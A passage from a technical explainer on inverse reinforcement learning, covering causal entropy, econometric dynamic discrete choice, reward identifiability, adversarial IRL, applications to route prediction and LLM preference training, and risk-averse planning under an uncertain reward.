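When outcomes are random, the entropy of a path also includes randomness that the agent did not choose. At the fork, the footpath's uncertain destination has an entropy of 0.33, while the ferry's has none. With no other evidence, maximising path entropy would give the footpath a probability of 58 per cent, only because its destination is random.

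To keep the calculation tractable, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential of each path's reward by the probabilities of its transitions. They presented this as an approximation for problems in which random transitions have little effect on behaviour. In terms of soft values, it replaces the expected future value, Σ T(s'|s, a) V_soft(s'), with

log Σ T(s'|s, a) exp V_soft(s').

Taking exponentials before averaging gives good outcomes far too much weight. With α = 5, the footpath's weight in the path model is 0.9e⁵ + 0.1e^(5x), and the ferry's is e^2.5. The two models predict the following:

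| Swamp's reward | Probability of walking, causal entropy | Probability of walking, path model |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73.1% | 91.6% |
| −10 | 4.7% | 91.6% |
| −1,000 | almost 0 | 91.6% |

In the path model, a very low reward for the swamp can only reduce the swamp's own term to zero, and the term for the town is enough to keep the traveller walking. If a real traveller took the ferry half the time, fitting the causal model would give x = −4, but no value of x would fit the path model.

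*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the error as letting the agent choose a lucky transition in exchange for a lower reward. The reduction is the negative logarithm of the transition's probability, which is only 0.11 for reaching the town. No agent can actually choose how a chance transition turns out, and a path that includes a transition with probability 0.01 can never be more than 1 per cent likely.

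Causal entropy fixes this by counting only the randomness of each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. The average over next states then stays outside the exponential, as in the soft Bellman equation. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects a later claim that the wrong formula also solves the causal problem.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The demonstrations were five short hovering attempts by a deliberately noisy controller. A method that searches for costs under which the demonstrations are optimal did badly, because no cost function made them optimal. The controller computed from the causal entropy model's costs flew better than the demonstrator. For quadratic costs like these, the theory guarantees that this controller does at least as well as the demonstrator.

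### Randomness as unseen preferences

Econometricians had been using the same equations for two decades. In Rust's model of engine replacement, factors that only Zurcher observes, such as a strange engine noise, add a shock ε(a) to the value of each action a. He takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, with mean zero and scale σ. Rawat and Rust show that the probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), and that the expected value of the best action, before the shocks are known, is

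σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

With σ = 1, these are the softmax policy and the soft value. In the months when Zurcher chooses an action, its average shock is −σ log π(a|s), because he takes a rare action only when its shock is unusually large. For an action he takes one month in a hundred, this is 4.6σ. Averaged over his choices, the shock is σ times the entropy of the policy, so the entropy bonus, which looks like a preference for randomness, is the average of the part of the reward that the observer cannot see.

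Rawat and Rust prefer this interpretation because it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. The choice doesn't affect the fit, but it matters to anyone who acts on the result. If Zurcher's unusual decisions are mistakes, a program that always takes the action with the highest Q would do better than he does, but if they are responses to strange noises, the program would ignore information he was right to use.

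Under the econometric interpretation, the Boltzmann rule is also inconsistent. It uses Q\*, so it describes an agent who receives shocks today but expects none in the future.

The shocks have to be independent from month to month, which is implausible for a noisy engine. Rawat and Rust call this assumption and the Gumbel distribution restrictive, and explain that both assumptions keep the computation manageable.

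### Solving the dynamic program once

Rust's own estimation method solves the soft Bellman equation again for every trial value of the parameters, as the maximum entropy algorithm does. In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid this when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rawat and Rust describe how it works:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's policy directly, from how often each action occurs in each state.
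2. Holding that policy fixed, compute the expected discounted features that follow each action. Because the policy is fixed, value is linear in the reward, so this takes one linear system per feature.
3. Solve one more linear system for the expected future shocks, which depend only on the estimated policy.
4. Each action value is now w times known numbers, plus a known correction. Find the w that makes the recorded actions most probable, which is an ordinary logit regression.

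The observer needs the transition dynamics in steps 2 and 3, but only once. The search in step 4 doesn't involve any planning.

The two-state example takes a few lines. The demonstrator leaves A half the time. Leaving now leads to 1 visit to A and 9 to B, while staying one step longer leads to 2.636 and 7.364. Staying also brings future shocks worth 1.134, because the agent will face the choice again. Both actions are equally common, so they must have equal values:

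1.636 (R(A) − R(B)) + 1.134 = 0

This gives R(B) − R(A) = 0.693, the same answer that the iterative algorithm approaches step by step.

The first step estimates action frequencies poorly in rarely visited states, and the errors carry over into every later step, so the final estimates are less precise than those from the full method. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed using the estimated reward to compute a better policy and then repeating the procedure. If this converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the actions directly, usually with much less planning. Later estimators replace the transition probabilities with recorded transitions.

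### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Road networks suit these methods because a turn reliably leads to the same street, so the flaw in the 2008 version does no harm. For their Pittsburgh taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues collected 12 weeks of GPS data, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible transitions between them. The reward had 22 features, which recorded the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the kind of turn. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest, given the start and the destination:

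| Model | Distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based (Boltzmann) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the distance that taxi drivers travelled, though Rawat and Rust give this figure as the share of paths. The method got only about half of the trips nearly right. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts 72 per cent of the distance, so learning their preferences added about six percentage points. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also used the drivers' data to predict the next turn and to guess the destination from the first part of a trip.

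Barnes and colleagues (2023) worked at a far larger scale in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, using a road network with 200 million states and training for 1.4 GPU-years. They compared their method with an existing system that combined travel times with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent for cars worldwide, and from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller region. These are relative improvements of 16 and 24 per cent.

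Their final method, RHIP, uses the soft Bellman equation for the first ten steps and assumes the best route after that. It trains 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy, but is hardly more accurate. In nine test cities, the share of exact matches for car trips depended much more on the form of the reward:

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a parameter per road segment |
|---|---|---|
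| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian (MAP) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward adds four to five points with every method, while the three probabilistic methods score within half a point of each other. This suggests that, for everyday driving, a detailed reward matters more than the exact model of human randomness.

Most of the 360 million parameters belong to individual road segments, and some of them correct errors in the map rather than represent drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for that segment. The bonus improves recommendations in Nottingham but does not carry over to gates elsewhere.

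Barnes and colleagues also found that maximum entropy became unstable when road costs got close to zero. Without discounting, the soft value sums over all routes to the destination, including those with loops. If each extra loop adds almost no cost, the sum can become infinite.

### Text generation as a case of known dynamics

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition appends the token to the text, so the dynamics are known exactly and only the reward is unknown. For example, if the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is" with probability 1.

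Since nothing is random except the choice of tokens, path entropy and causal entropy agree. In the maximum entropy model, the probability of a whole response is proportional to exp(βr), where r is its reward and β a constant. For two responses to the same prompt, it follows that

r(first) − r(second) = (log P(first) − log P(second)) / β.

The sum over all possible responses has cancelled out. It would be infeasible to compute, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

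Companies usually learn the reward from people's choices between two responses, because choosing is easier than writing an ideal response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model under which the probability of preferring a response is a softmax over the two rewards. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the formula above to express the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities, and adjusts those until they fit the choices. DPO measures these probabilities relative to the starting model's, because a penalty for departing from that model replaces the entropy bonus.

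Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as inverse reinforcement learning, though the evidence is judges' comparisons of finished texts rather than a demonstrator's behaviour. Because the texts are finished, the judges don't have to consider where an action might lead.

When a user replies, the next state contains words that the language model did not generate, so the transition dynamics include the probability of each possible reply. The same is true when the model searches the web and the results are added to the text. Training on single responses avoids this by stopping before the reply, but the reward then includes the judges' guesses about what the user would do next.

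Suppose the demonstrations are a support agent's conversations, and the agent answers a vague question immediately instead of asking what the customer meant. The agent may think clarifying questions are annoying, or may expect most customers to leave without answering them. An observer needs to know how often customers reply to tell which explanation is right.

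## What behaviour leaves undetermined even when the dynamics are known

More demonstrations give the observer a more precise estimate of the demonstrator's policy, but infinitely many rewards would remain possible even if the observer knew the dynamics and the exact probability of every action in every state. Identifiability is the question of how much of the reward an observer could determine from that knowledge.

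In a variant of the two-state example, the agent in A presses one of two buttons. Red keeps it in A, and green moves it to B, where it stays permanently and has no more choices to make. It presses green 90 per cent of the time. This behaviour does not show whether the agent wants to be in B or just enjoys pressing the green button.

### Only differences between action values show

Under the softmax model, log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the observer compares two actions:

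Q_soft(s, a) − Q_soft(s, b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

In the example, green's action value exceeds red's by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. The agent's choices reveal this difference and nothing else. They don't show how much of it comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. Writing out Q_soft and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) V(s').

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the formula except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any choice of V, with one number per state, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has V as its soft values. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With N states and k actions, the reward consists of Nk numbers. The policy supplies only N(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state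 sum to 1, so N numbers remain undetermined.

These three rewards all make the agent press green exactly 90 per cent of the time when γ = 0.9:

| Reward | Pressing red | Pressing green | Each step in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the policy | −2.30 | −0.11 | 0 |
| The agent likes B | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |
| The agent likes the green button | 0 | 22.92 | 0 |

The green button's reward in the last row is large because the agent can press it only once, whereas it can enjoy B forever.

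The first row comes from setting V = 0 in every state, which leaves R(s, a) = log π(a|s). This reward fits any softmax policy perfectly. The exponentials of log π(a|s) sum to 1 in each state, so the soft value is log 1 = 0, as assumed. An agent with this reward has no reason to think ahead, because every state it could reach has the same soft value. The observer can therefore always explain far-sighted behaviour as immediate preferences.

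### Potential shaping and redistribution

One source of the ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s'. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this doesn't change which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path, with discounting:

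[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms in between cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀) after n steps, and γⁿΦ(s_n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The path's total reward therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did.

Every policy's value from a state s therefore changes by −Φ(s), and so does the value of every action in s, so the differences between action values stay the same. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so softmax policies are also unchanged. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

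Ng and colleagues also proved that no other addition is safe in every MDP. But an observer who knows the dynamics is dealing with one particular MDP, where a further change is also undetectable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it S'-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same:

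Σ T(s'|s, a) R₁(s, a, s') = Σ T(s'|s, a) R₂(s, a, s'), for every s and a.

In the fork example, suppose the observer no longer knows the town's reward. With α = 5, if the traveller walks 73 per cent of the time, the observer can infer that the footpath is worth 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the ferry. A town worth 1 and a swamp worth −2 would explain this, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. So would a town worth 0.5 and a swamp worth 2.5. The traveller can't choose the town without risking the swamp, so the observer can't tell the two explanations apart, however many walks they see. Redistribution can also change the reward of an impossible move by any amount.

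Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, account for all the ambiguity under both the softmax model and the Boltzmann rule. Cao and colleagues don't need redistribution because they write the reward as R(s, a), which already averages over the next states. The reward for the footpath is then a single number, 0.7, which depends on the 0.9 probability of reaching the town. An observer who assumes perfect optimality learns even less and must choose from the larger cone of feasible rewards.

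### The same fit, different advice

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that all rewards that fit a softmax or Boltzmann policy rank every policy in the same order, so an apprentice can plan with any of them.

However, the reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the demonstrator was that a reward remains useful when the dynamics change. Suppose someone rewires the buttons so that red now leads to B and green keeps the agent in A. If the agent likes B, it should press red. Under either of the other two rewards in the table, the best policy is to keep pressing green.

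The log-policy reward has soft values of zero under any dynamics T, so a softmax agent with this reward repeats the demonstrator's original action probabilities in every new environment. An observer who accepts any reward that fits the behaviour perfectly may therefore learn nothing beyond the demonstrator's policy.

Redistribution causes a similar problem at the fork. If the chance of reaching the town drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the footpath is now worth −0.5 to a traveller who values the town at 1 and the swamp at −2, so that traveller should take the ferry. The footpath is worth 1.5 to a traveller who values them at 0.5 and 2.5, who should therefore walk.

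Even a tiny change in the dynamics can have large effects. Suppose the town is worth −99 and the swamp 898. The footpath is still worth 0.7, so this reward fits as well as the others. If the chance of reaching the town falls by one percentage point, the footpath's value rises to 10.67. If the town is instead worth 101 and the swamp −902, which also fits, the same change lowers the footpath's value to −9.33. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, however small the change in the transition probabilities, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders in the new environment.

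The theorem describes the worst case, which requires rewards that few observers would consider plausible. If the observer knows that the town and the swamp are each worth between −10 and 10, a change of one percentage point can shift the footpath's value by at most 0.2. A bound on the rewards or a sensible prior therefore protects somewhat against small changes in the dynamics, but much less against large ones such as rewired buttons.

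A different discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping. If the observer learns a shaped reward under γ but plans with γ', the shaping terms no longer cancel. They leave an additional reward of (γ − γ')Φ(s') for arriving in s'. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this can outweigh the true reward even when the two discount factors are nearly equal.

### What would settle the reward

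The observer needs to know something more to find V. One possibility is to know the reward of one action in every state. Call that action a₀ and its reward g(s). The formula for R then becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ T(s'|s, a₀) V(s')

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes a₀ and receives g(s) − log π(a₀|s). It has exactly one solution, which the observer can find by inverting a matrix. The formula then gives the rewards of all the other actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that the observer only needs to know the average reward of some fixed mixture of actions in each state.

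Economists often set the reward of an "outside option", such as staying out of a market, to zero. This works only if the assumption is true, or wrong by the same amount in every state. In the button example, suppose the observer takes B's reward to be zero. If the observer also assumes that pressing red has zero reward, pressing green must have a reward of 22.92. If the observer instead assumes that pressing green has zero reward, pressing red must have a reward of −2.29. Both sets of rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, so the data can't show which assumption is right.

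Another option is to watch the same reward at work in a second environment, or under a second discount factor. After someone rewires the buttons, an agent that likes B will switch to red, while one that likes the green button will stick with green. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. Let T and γ describe one environment, and T̃ and γ̃ the other. Consider functions w and w̃ of the states that satisfy

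w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s, a) w̃(s'), for every s and a.

The left side of the equation covers every change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged in the first environment, and the right side does the same for the second. If the equation forces at least one of the functions to be constant, only a constant shift in the reward leaves both policies unchanged, so the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

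The rewired buttons meet this condition. The original buttons also meet it under two different discount factors, because a more patient agent puts more weight on reaching B but not on the pleasure of pressing green. With N states and k actions, there are kN equations for 2N unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Cao and colleagues warn that the solution may be unstable in practice. If the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The observer also needs two demonstrators with identical tastes, or one whose tastes haven't changed.

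*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a reward that fits two demonstrators also gives the right policy in a third environment. This goal is less demanding than recovering the reward itself, and it is what an apprentice needs.

#### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with only one environment can assume that the agent cares about where it is and not about what it does. R(s) then cancels when the observer compares an action a with a reference action a₀:

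log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ Σ [T(s'|s, a) − T(s'|s, a₀)] V(s')

These equations are linear in V, and Cao and colleagues show that the equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when they determine V up to a constant. The original buttons give one equation, 2.20 = 0.9 [V(B) − V(A)], so V(B) − V(A) = 2.44. This leads to the second row of the table, where the agent likes B.

Larger problems may have more equations than unknowns, and the equations may have no solution. The observer could then conclude that no reward on states alone fits the behaviour. With the two buttons a solution always exists, so an observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the state will conclude that the agent likes B even if it really likes the green button.

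When transitions are deterministic, each equation compares two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. Two states are linked if an equation compares them or a chain of such comparisons connects them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when every pair of states is linked.

This can fail, for example, for a commuter who chooses where to work each day and where to spend each evening, but always alternates between the two. Workplaces are linked to other workplaces and evening places to other evening places, but the two groups are not linked to each other. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every evening and subtracting 1.11 from that of every working day leaves her choices unchanged. An observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she prefers evenings to work, because she has never been able to have more of one and less of the other, and so couldn't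 predict whether she would retire if she had the chance.

Random transitions make the condition harder to meet. The fork links the inn, the town and the swamp, but a single choice between two actions there can't determine the relative values of all three. Cao and colleagues show that links are enough if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. In the extreme case of only one action, the agent never makes a choice that could reveal its reward, even if every state is linked to every other.

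#### A known deadline

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a case where the reward may depend on more than the state. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the dynamics are deterministic, the reward function is the same at every step, and the agent stops after a known number of steps.

The deadline helps because it changes how far ahead the agent looks. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the agent's choices reveal differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, its choices also reveal how it compares the states in which it could take the last step. Working backwards, the observer can separate immediate rewards from future ones, provided that the agent could be in any state when it makes its last choice.

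Whether this works depends on the loops in the graph of possible moves. It works if the agent can get from every state to every other and the loop lengths have no common factor greater than 1, so that the agent isn't forced to alternate as the commuter is. It also works if the agent can stay put in its starting state and reach every state within d moves, provided the deadline is at least d + 1 steps. Cao and colleagues extend these results to a known final reward, and to random transitions when there are enough actions with independent effects.

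### Adversarial learning and the disabled ant

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to learn rewards that would still work when the dynamics changed. They built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), in which a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the apprentice's, while the apprentice learns to make the two indistinguishable. Both improve until the classifier gives every action a probability of 0.5. The classifier then contains no reward that could be used elsewhere.

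Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the classifier a particular form. The probability that an action came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the apprentice's policy and f is a function that the classifier learns. When the apprentice matches the demonstrator and D = 0.5, exp(f) must equal π(a|s), so f = log π(a|s). This is the log-policy reward again, which only leads to copying. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

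f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. Learning them does not require a formula for the dynamics, because the apprentice practises in the environment.

If training succeeds completely, g equals the true reward plus a constant. But the proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and all states are linked. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what the actions must be able to do, and that their conditions are not sufficient on some readings.

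Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on random MDPs with 16 states and four actions. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, and a shaped one when it could also depend on the action. When they then changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random. The proof of exact recovery doesn't cover these random transitions, but the linear equations explain the result. Three comparisons in each of 16 states give 48 equations, which are generally enough to find 16 values up to a constant.

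In a second test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze after the experimenters moved a wall. The point reached the goal consistently only with AIRL using a state-only reward. The state-action rewards encouraged the point to follow its old path, which was now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forward. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs, so its old gait no longer worked. They reused GAIL's policy unchanged. For the other methods, they kept the learned reward and used it to train a new policy for the altered body. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories.

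| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL, same policy | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, but with the other learned methods it didn't move forward at all. GAIL was among the methods that failed, even though it had done slightly better than AIRL on a standard test with an intact ant. On that test GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL scored 1,239, or 1,089 when its reward depended only on the state.

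The comparison is somewhat unfair to GAIL, since its policy was not trained with the damaged body. GAN-GCL's policy was, but GAN-GCL had already done badly on the intact ant, so its failure is little evidence about transfer. The random MDPs provide cleaner evidence, because the same method succeeded or failed depending on whether the reward could include actions.

Later results with AIRL are mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) reran it on the disabled ant, using Fu and colleagues' code for the environment, and couldn't match the reported performance. In *oIRL* (2020), where the ant had to crawl sideways, AIRL scored 134.3 with one leg shortened but −11.6 with all the legs doubled in length. Restricting the reward to states can evidently help it transfer to a changed body, but not reliably.

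### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that behaviour may determine what would happen after a change even when it doesn't determine the reward. Their examples include firms entering and leaving a market and farmers choosing how to use land. In both cases, they find that the data determine some predictions but not others.

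Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all rewards that fit the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Potential shaping changes the value of both policies by the same amount, and redistribution changes neither. In the button example, always pressing green is worth 22.92 more than always pressing red under all three rewards in the table. The observer can therefore calculate how much the agent would lose without the green button, even without knowing which reward leads the agent to press it.

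The simplest way to calculate such differences is to use log π(a|s) as the reward. This reward gives the correct differences under the old dynamics, though it is useless for predicting behaviour under new ones. Van der Laan and colleagues use it to construct confidence intervals for the differences without first settling on a reward.

The same reasoning covers changes to the available actions. If a platform removes an option, or a hospital stops offering a treatment, all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour predict the same new behaviour. Because the agent also loses the option in the future, it will tend to avoid states in which it used to rely on that option. The remaining actions therefore don't share the lost option's probability in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

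The observer can also predict the effect of a penalty of known size. If pressing green starts to incur a penalty of 1, the observer can subtract 1 from the reward for pressing green in every row of the table, and the rows will still differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour. But if someone halves the reward for being in B, the prediction depends on the row. An agent that likes B will press green less often, while one that likes the button won't change its behaviour.

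When the rewards that fit the behaviour give different answers to a question, the observer may still be able to narrow the range of possible answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* how to calculate the tightest bounds that the data and the observer's assumptions allow. If the answer is a single number, the possible values form an interval.

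Suppose again that the footpath at the fork is worth 0.7 and the observer doesn't know the town's reward. The chance of reaching the town by the footpath then falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If the observer knows only that the swamp's reward is between −2 and 0.5, the footpath could now be worth between 0.40 and 0.68, and the observer can't tell whether it still beats the ferry's 0.5. If the observer can rule out swamp rewards below −1, the lower end rises to 0.51, and the footpath is the better choice under every reward that fits.

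## Planning with an uncertain reward, and why uncertain dynamics are harder

An apprentice may have to act while several rewards still fit the demonstrator's behaviour, and those rewards may call for different actions. It could compute the best policy for each reward, but it can follow only one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, if the dynamics are known and the apprentice has a posterior over rewards, it can average the rewards under that posterior and follow the policy that is optimal for the average.

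### The mean-reward theorem

The loss of a policy π under a reward R is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for R:

loss(π, R) = V\*(s, R) − V^π(s, R), where s is the starting state.

The apprentice wants the smallest expected loss over the posterior. The theorem is that the optimal policy for the mean reward, E[R], achieves this. The proof has three steps:

1. The expected loss is E[V\*(s, R)] − E[V^π(s, R)]. The first term is the same for every π, so the apprentice only has to maximise E[V^π(s, R)].
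2. The value of a fixed policy is its occupancy times the reward. The occupancy depends on π, T and γ, and none of these varies with R. Therefore E[V^π(s, R)] = E[η^π · R] = η^π · E[R] = V^π(s, E[R]).
3. The policy that maximises V^π(s, E[R]) is, by definition, the optimal policy for E[R]. It is optimal from every starting state, so the apprentice doesn't need a different policy for each.

The result follows from the linearity used in step 2. It holds for a posterior of any shape, whichever behavioural model produced it, even when the rewards of different states are correlated.

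At the fork, an observer who had seen one walk gave the swamp's reward x a 94 per cent probability of being −2 and a 6 per cent probability of being −10. With the resulting mean of −2.49, the footpath is worth 0.65 and the ferry 0.5, so the apprentice should walk. Comparing expected losses leads to the same choice. Walking loses 0.6 relative to the ferry if x = −10, which is an expected loss of 0.04, while the ferry loses 0.2 relative to walking if x = −2, which is an expected loss of 0.19.

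Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem a little too broadly. They combine the losses from all starting states into one number using a p-norm, and they claim the result for every p. It holds for p = 1, which adds up the losses, and for any weighted average of them. It can fail for p = 2, which takes the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and these are the losses:

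| Starting state | Action | Loss under reward 1 | Loss under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0 | 1 |
| A | Right | 1.1 | 0 |
| B | Left | 0 | 1.1 |
| B | Right | 1 | 0 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward goes left in A and right in B, and its combined loss is 1 under either reward. Going left in both states has a combined loss of 0 under reward 1 and 1.49 under reward 2, so its average is lower, at 0.74. The error matters little in practice, because an apprentice starts in one state at a time, so its expected loss is a weighted average over starting states.

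A more important condition is that value must be a sum of discounted rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, mention an agent that collects gold coins in a maze and cares about the logarithm of the number it carries out. If a chest is equally likely to hold 1 coin or 100, the logarithm averages 2.3. A planner who assumed the average of 50.5 coins would calculate 3.9 and overvalue the trip.

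### When the average is not enough

The apprentice at the fork would make the same choice if it were certain that x = −2.49. Choosing this way is reasonable if only the average result matters, but a hospital robot that usually lifts patients well and occasionally drops one should be judged by a different standard.

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small grid where the apprentice knows every reward except one tile's. The demonstration is consistent with both cutting through that tile and going around it. Under the mean reward, cutting through is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. When they score each route by its mean minus two standard deviations, cutting through is worth only 2.7, so the apprentice goes around.

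A common measure of risk is value at risk, the level that a policy's value falls below in only, say, 10 per cent of cases. Conditional value at risk is the average over those worst cases, so it also reflects how bad they are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose a policy that maximises

λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk).

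With λ = 1, this gives the mean-reward policy again. At the fork, the footpath is worth −0.1 if x = −10 and 0.7 if x = −2. The worst 10 per cent of cases consist of the 6 per cent with x = −10 and another 4 per cent with x = −2, and the footpath's average value over them is 0.21. The apprentice therefore walks only if λ is above about 0.66.

This problem is tractable because the dynamics are known. Every sampled reward has the same set of possible occupancies, so a single linear program can find the best one. Optimising value at risk directly, however, is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every large case efficiently. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

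Brown, Niekum and Petrik tried their method on a machine whose parts are expensive to replace. As the machine ages, doing nothing stays cheap on average but becomes more likely to be very costly. The mean-reward policy never replaces the parts. With λ = 0, the policy always replaces them in the last of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the worst losses with a small drop in expected value. The researchers invented the cost distributions, so the example doesn't show how often caution would reduce expected value so little.

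The same sampled rewards can be used to estimate how bad a given policy might be. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) compute the policy's loss under each sample, sort the losses, and use a high percentile as the bound, with a margin for the limited number of samples. In tests on 200 random grids with one demonstration, the bound exceeded the actual loss by 0.94 on average. An earlier theoretical bound exceeded it by 143 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to come as close. The new bound held about 98 per cent of the time.

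In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum's bound correctly ranked a careful driver above one who ignored other cars, and both above one who tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the careful driver last, because lane use dominated the feature counts and the careful driver kept to the right-hand lane, while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random.

These bounds are only as good as the posterior. When the demonstrator acted randomly a fifth of the time but the observer assumed near-perfect rationality, the bound was often too low. The quality of the posterior also limits cautious planning, as Bajgar and colleagues' results on random grids show:

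| Policy | Expected return | Average return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 89.6 | 49.7 |

Cautious planning with ValueWalk's accurate samples brought a small improvement and a modest loss. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, it reduced expected return by 17 points and brought almost no improvement, probably because QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than its mean.

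### Learning about the reward while acting

Step 2 of the proof also fails if the apprentice changes its behavior in response to new evidence about the reward. It then visits different states under different rewards, so its occupancy depends on R.

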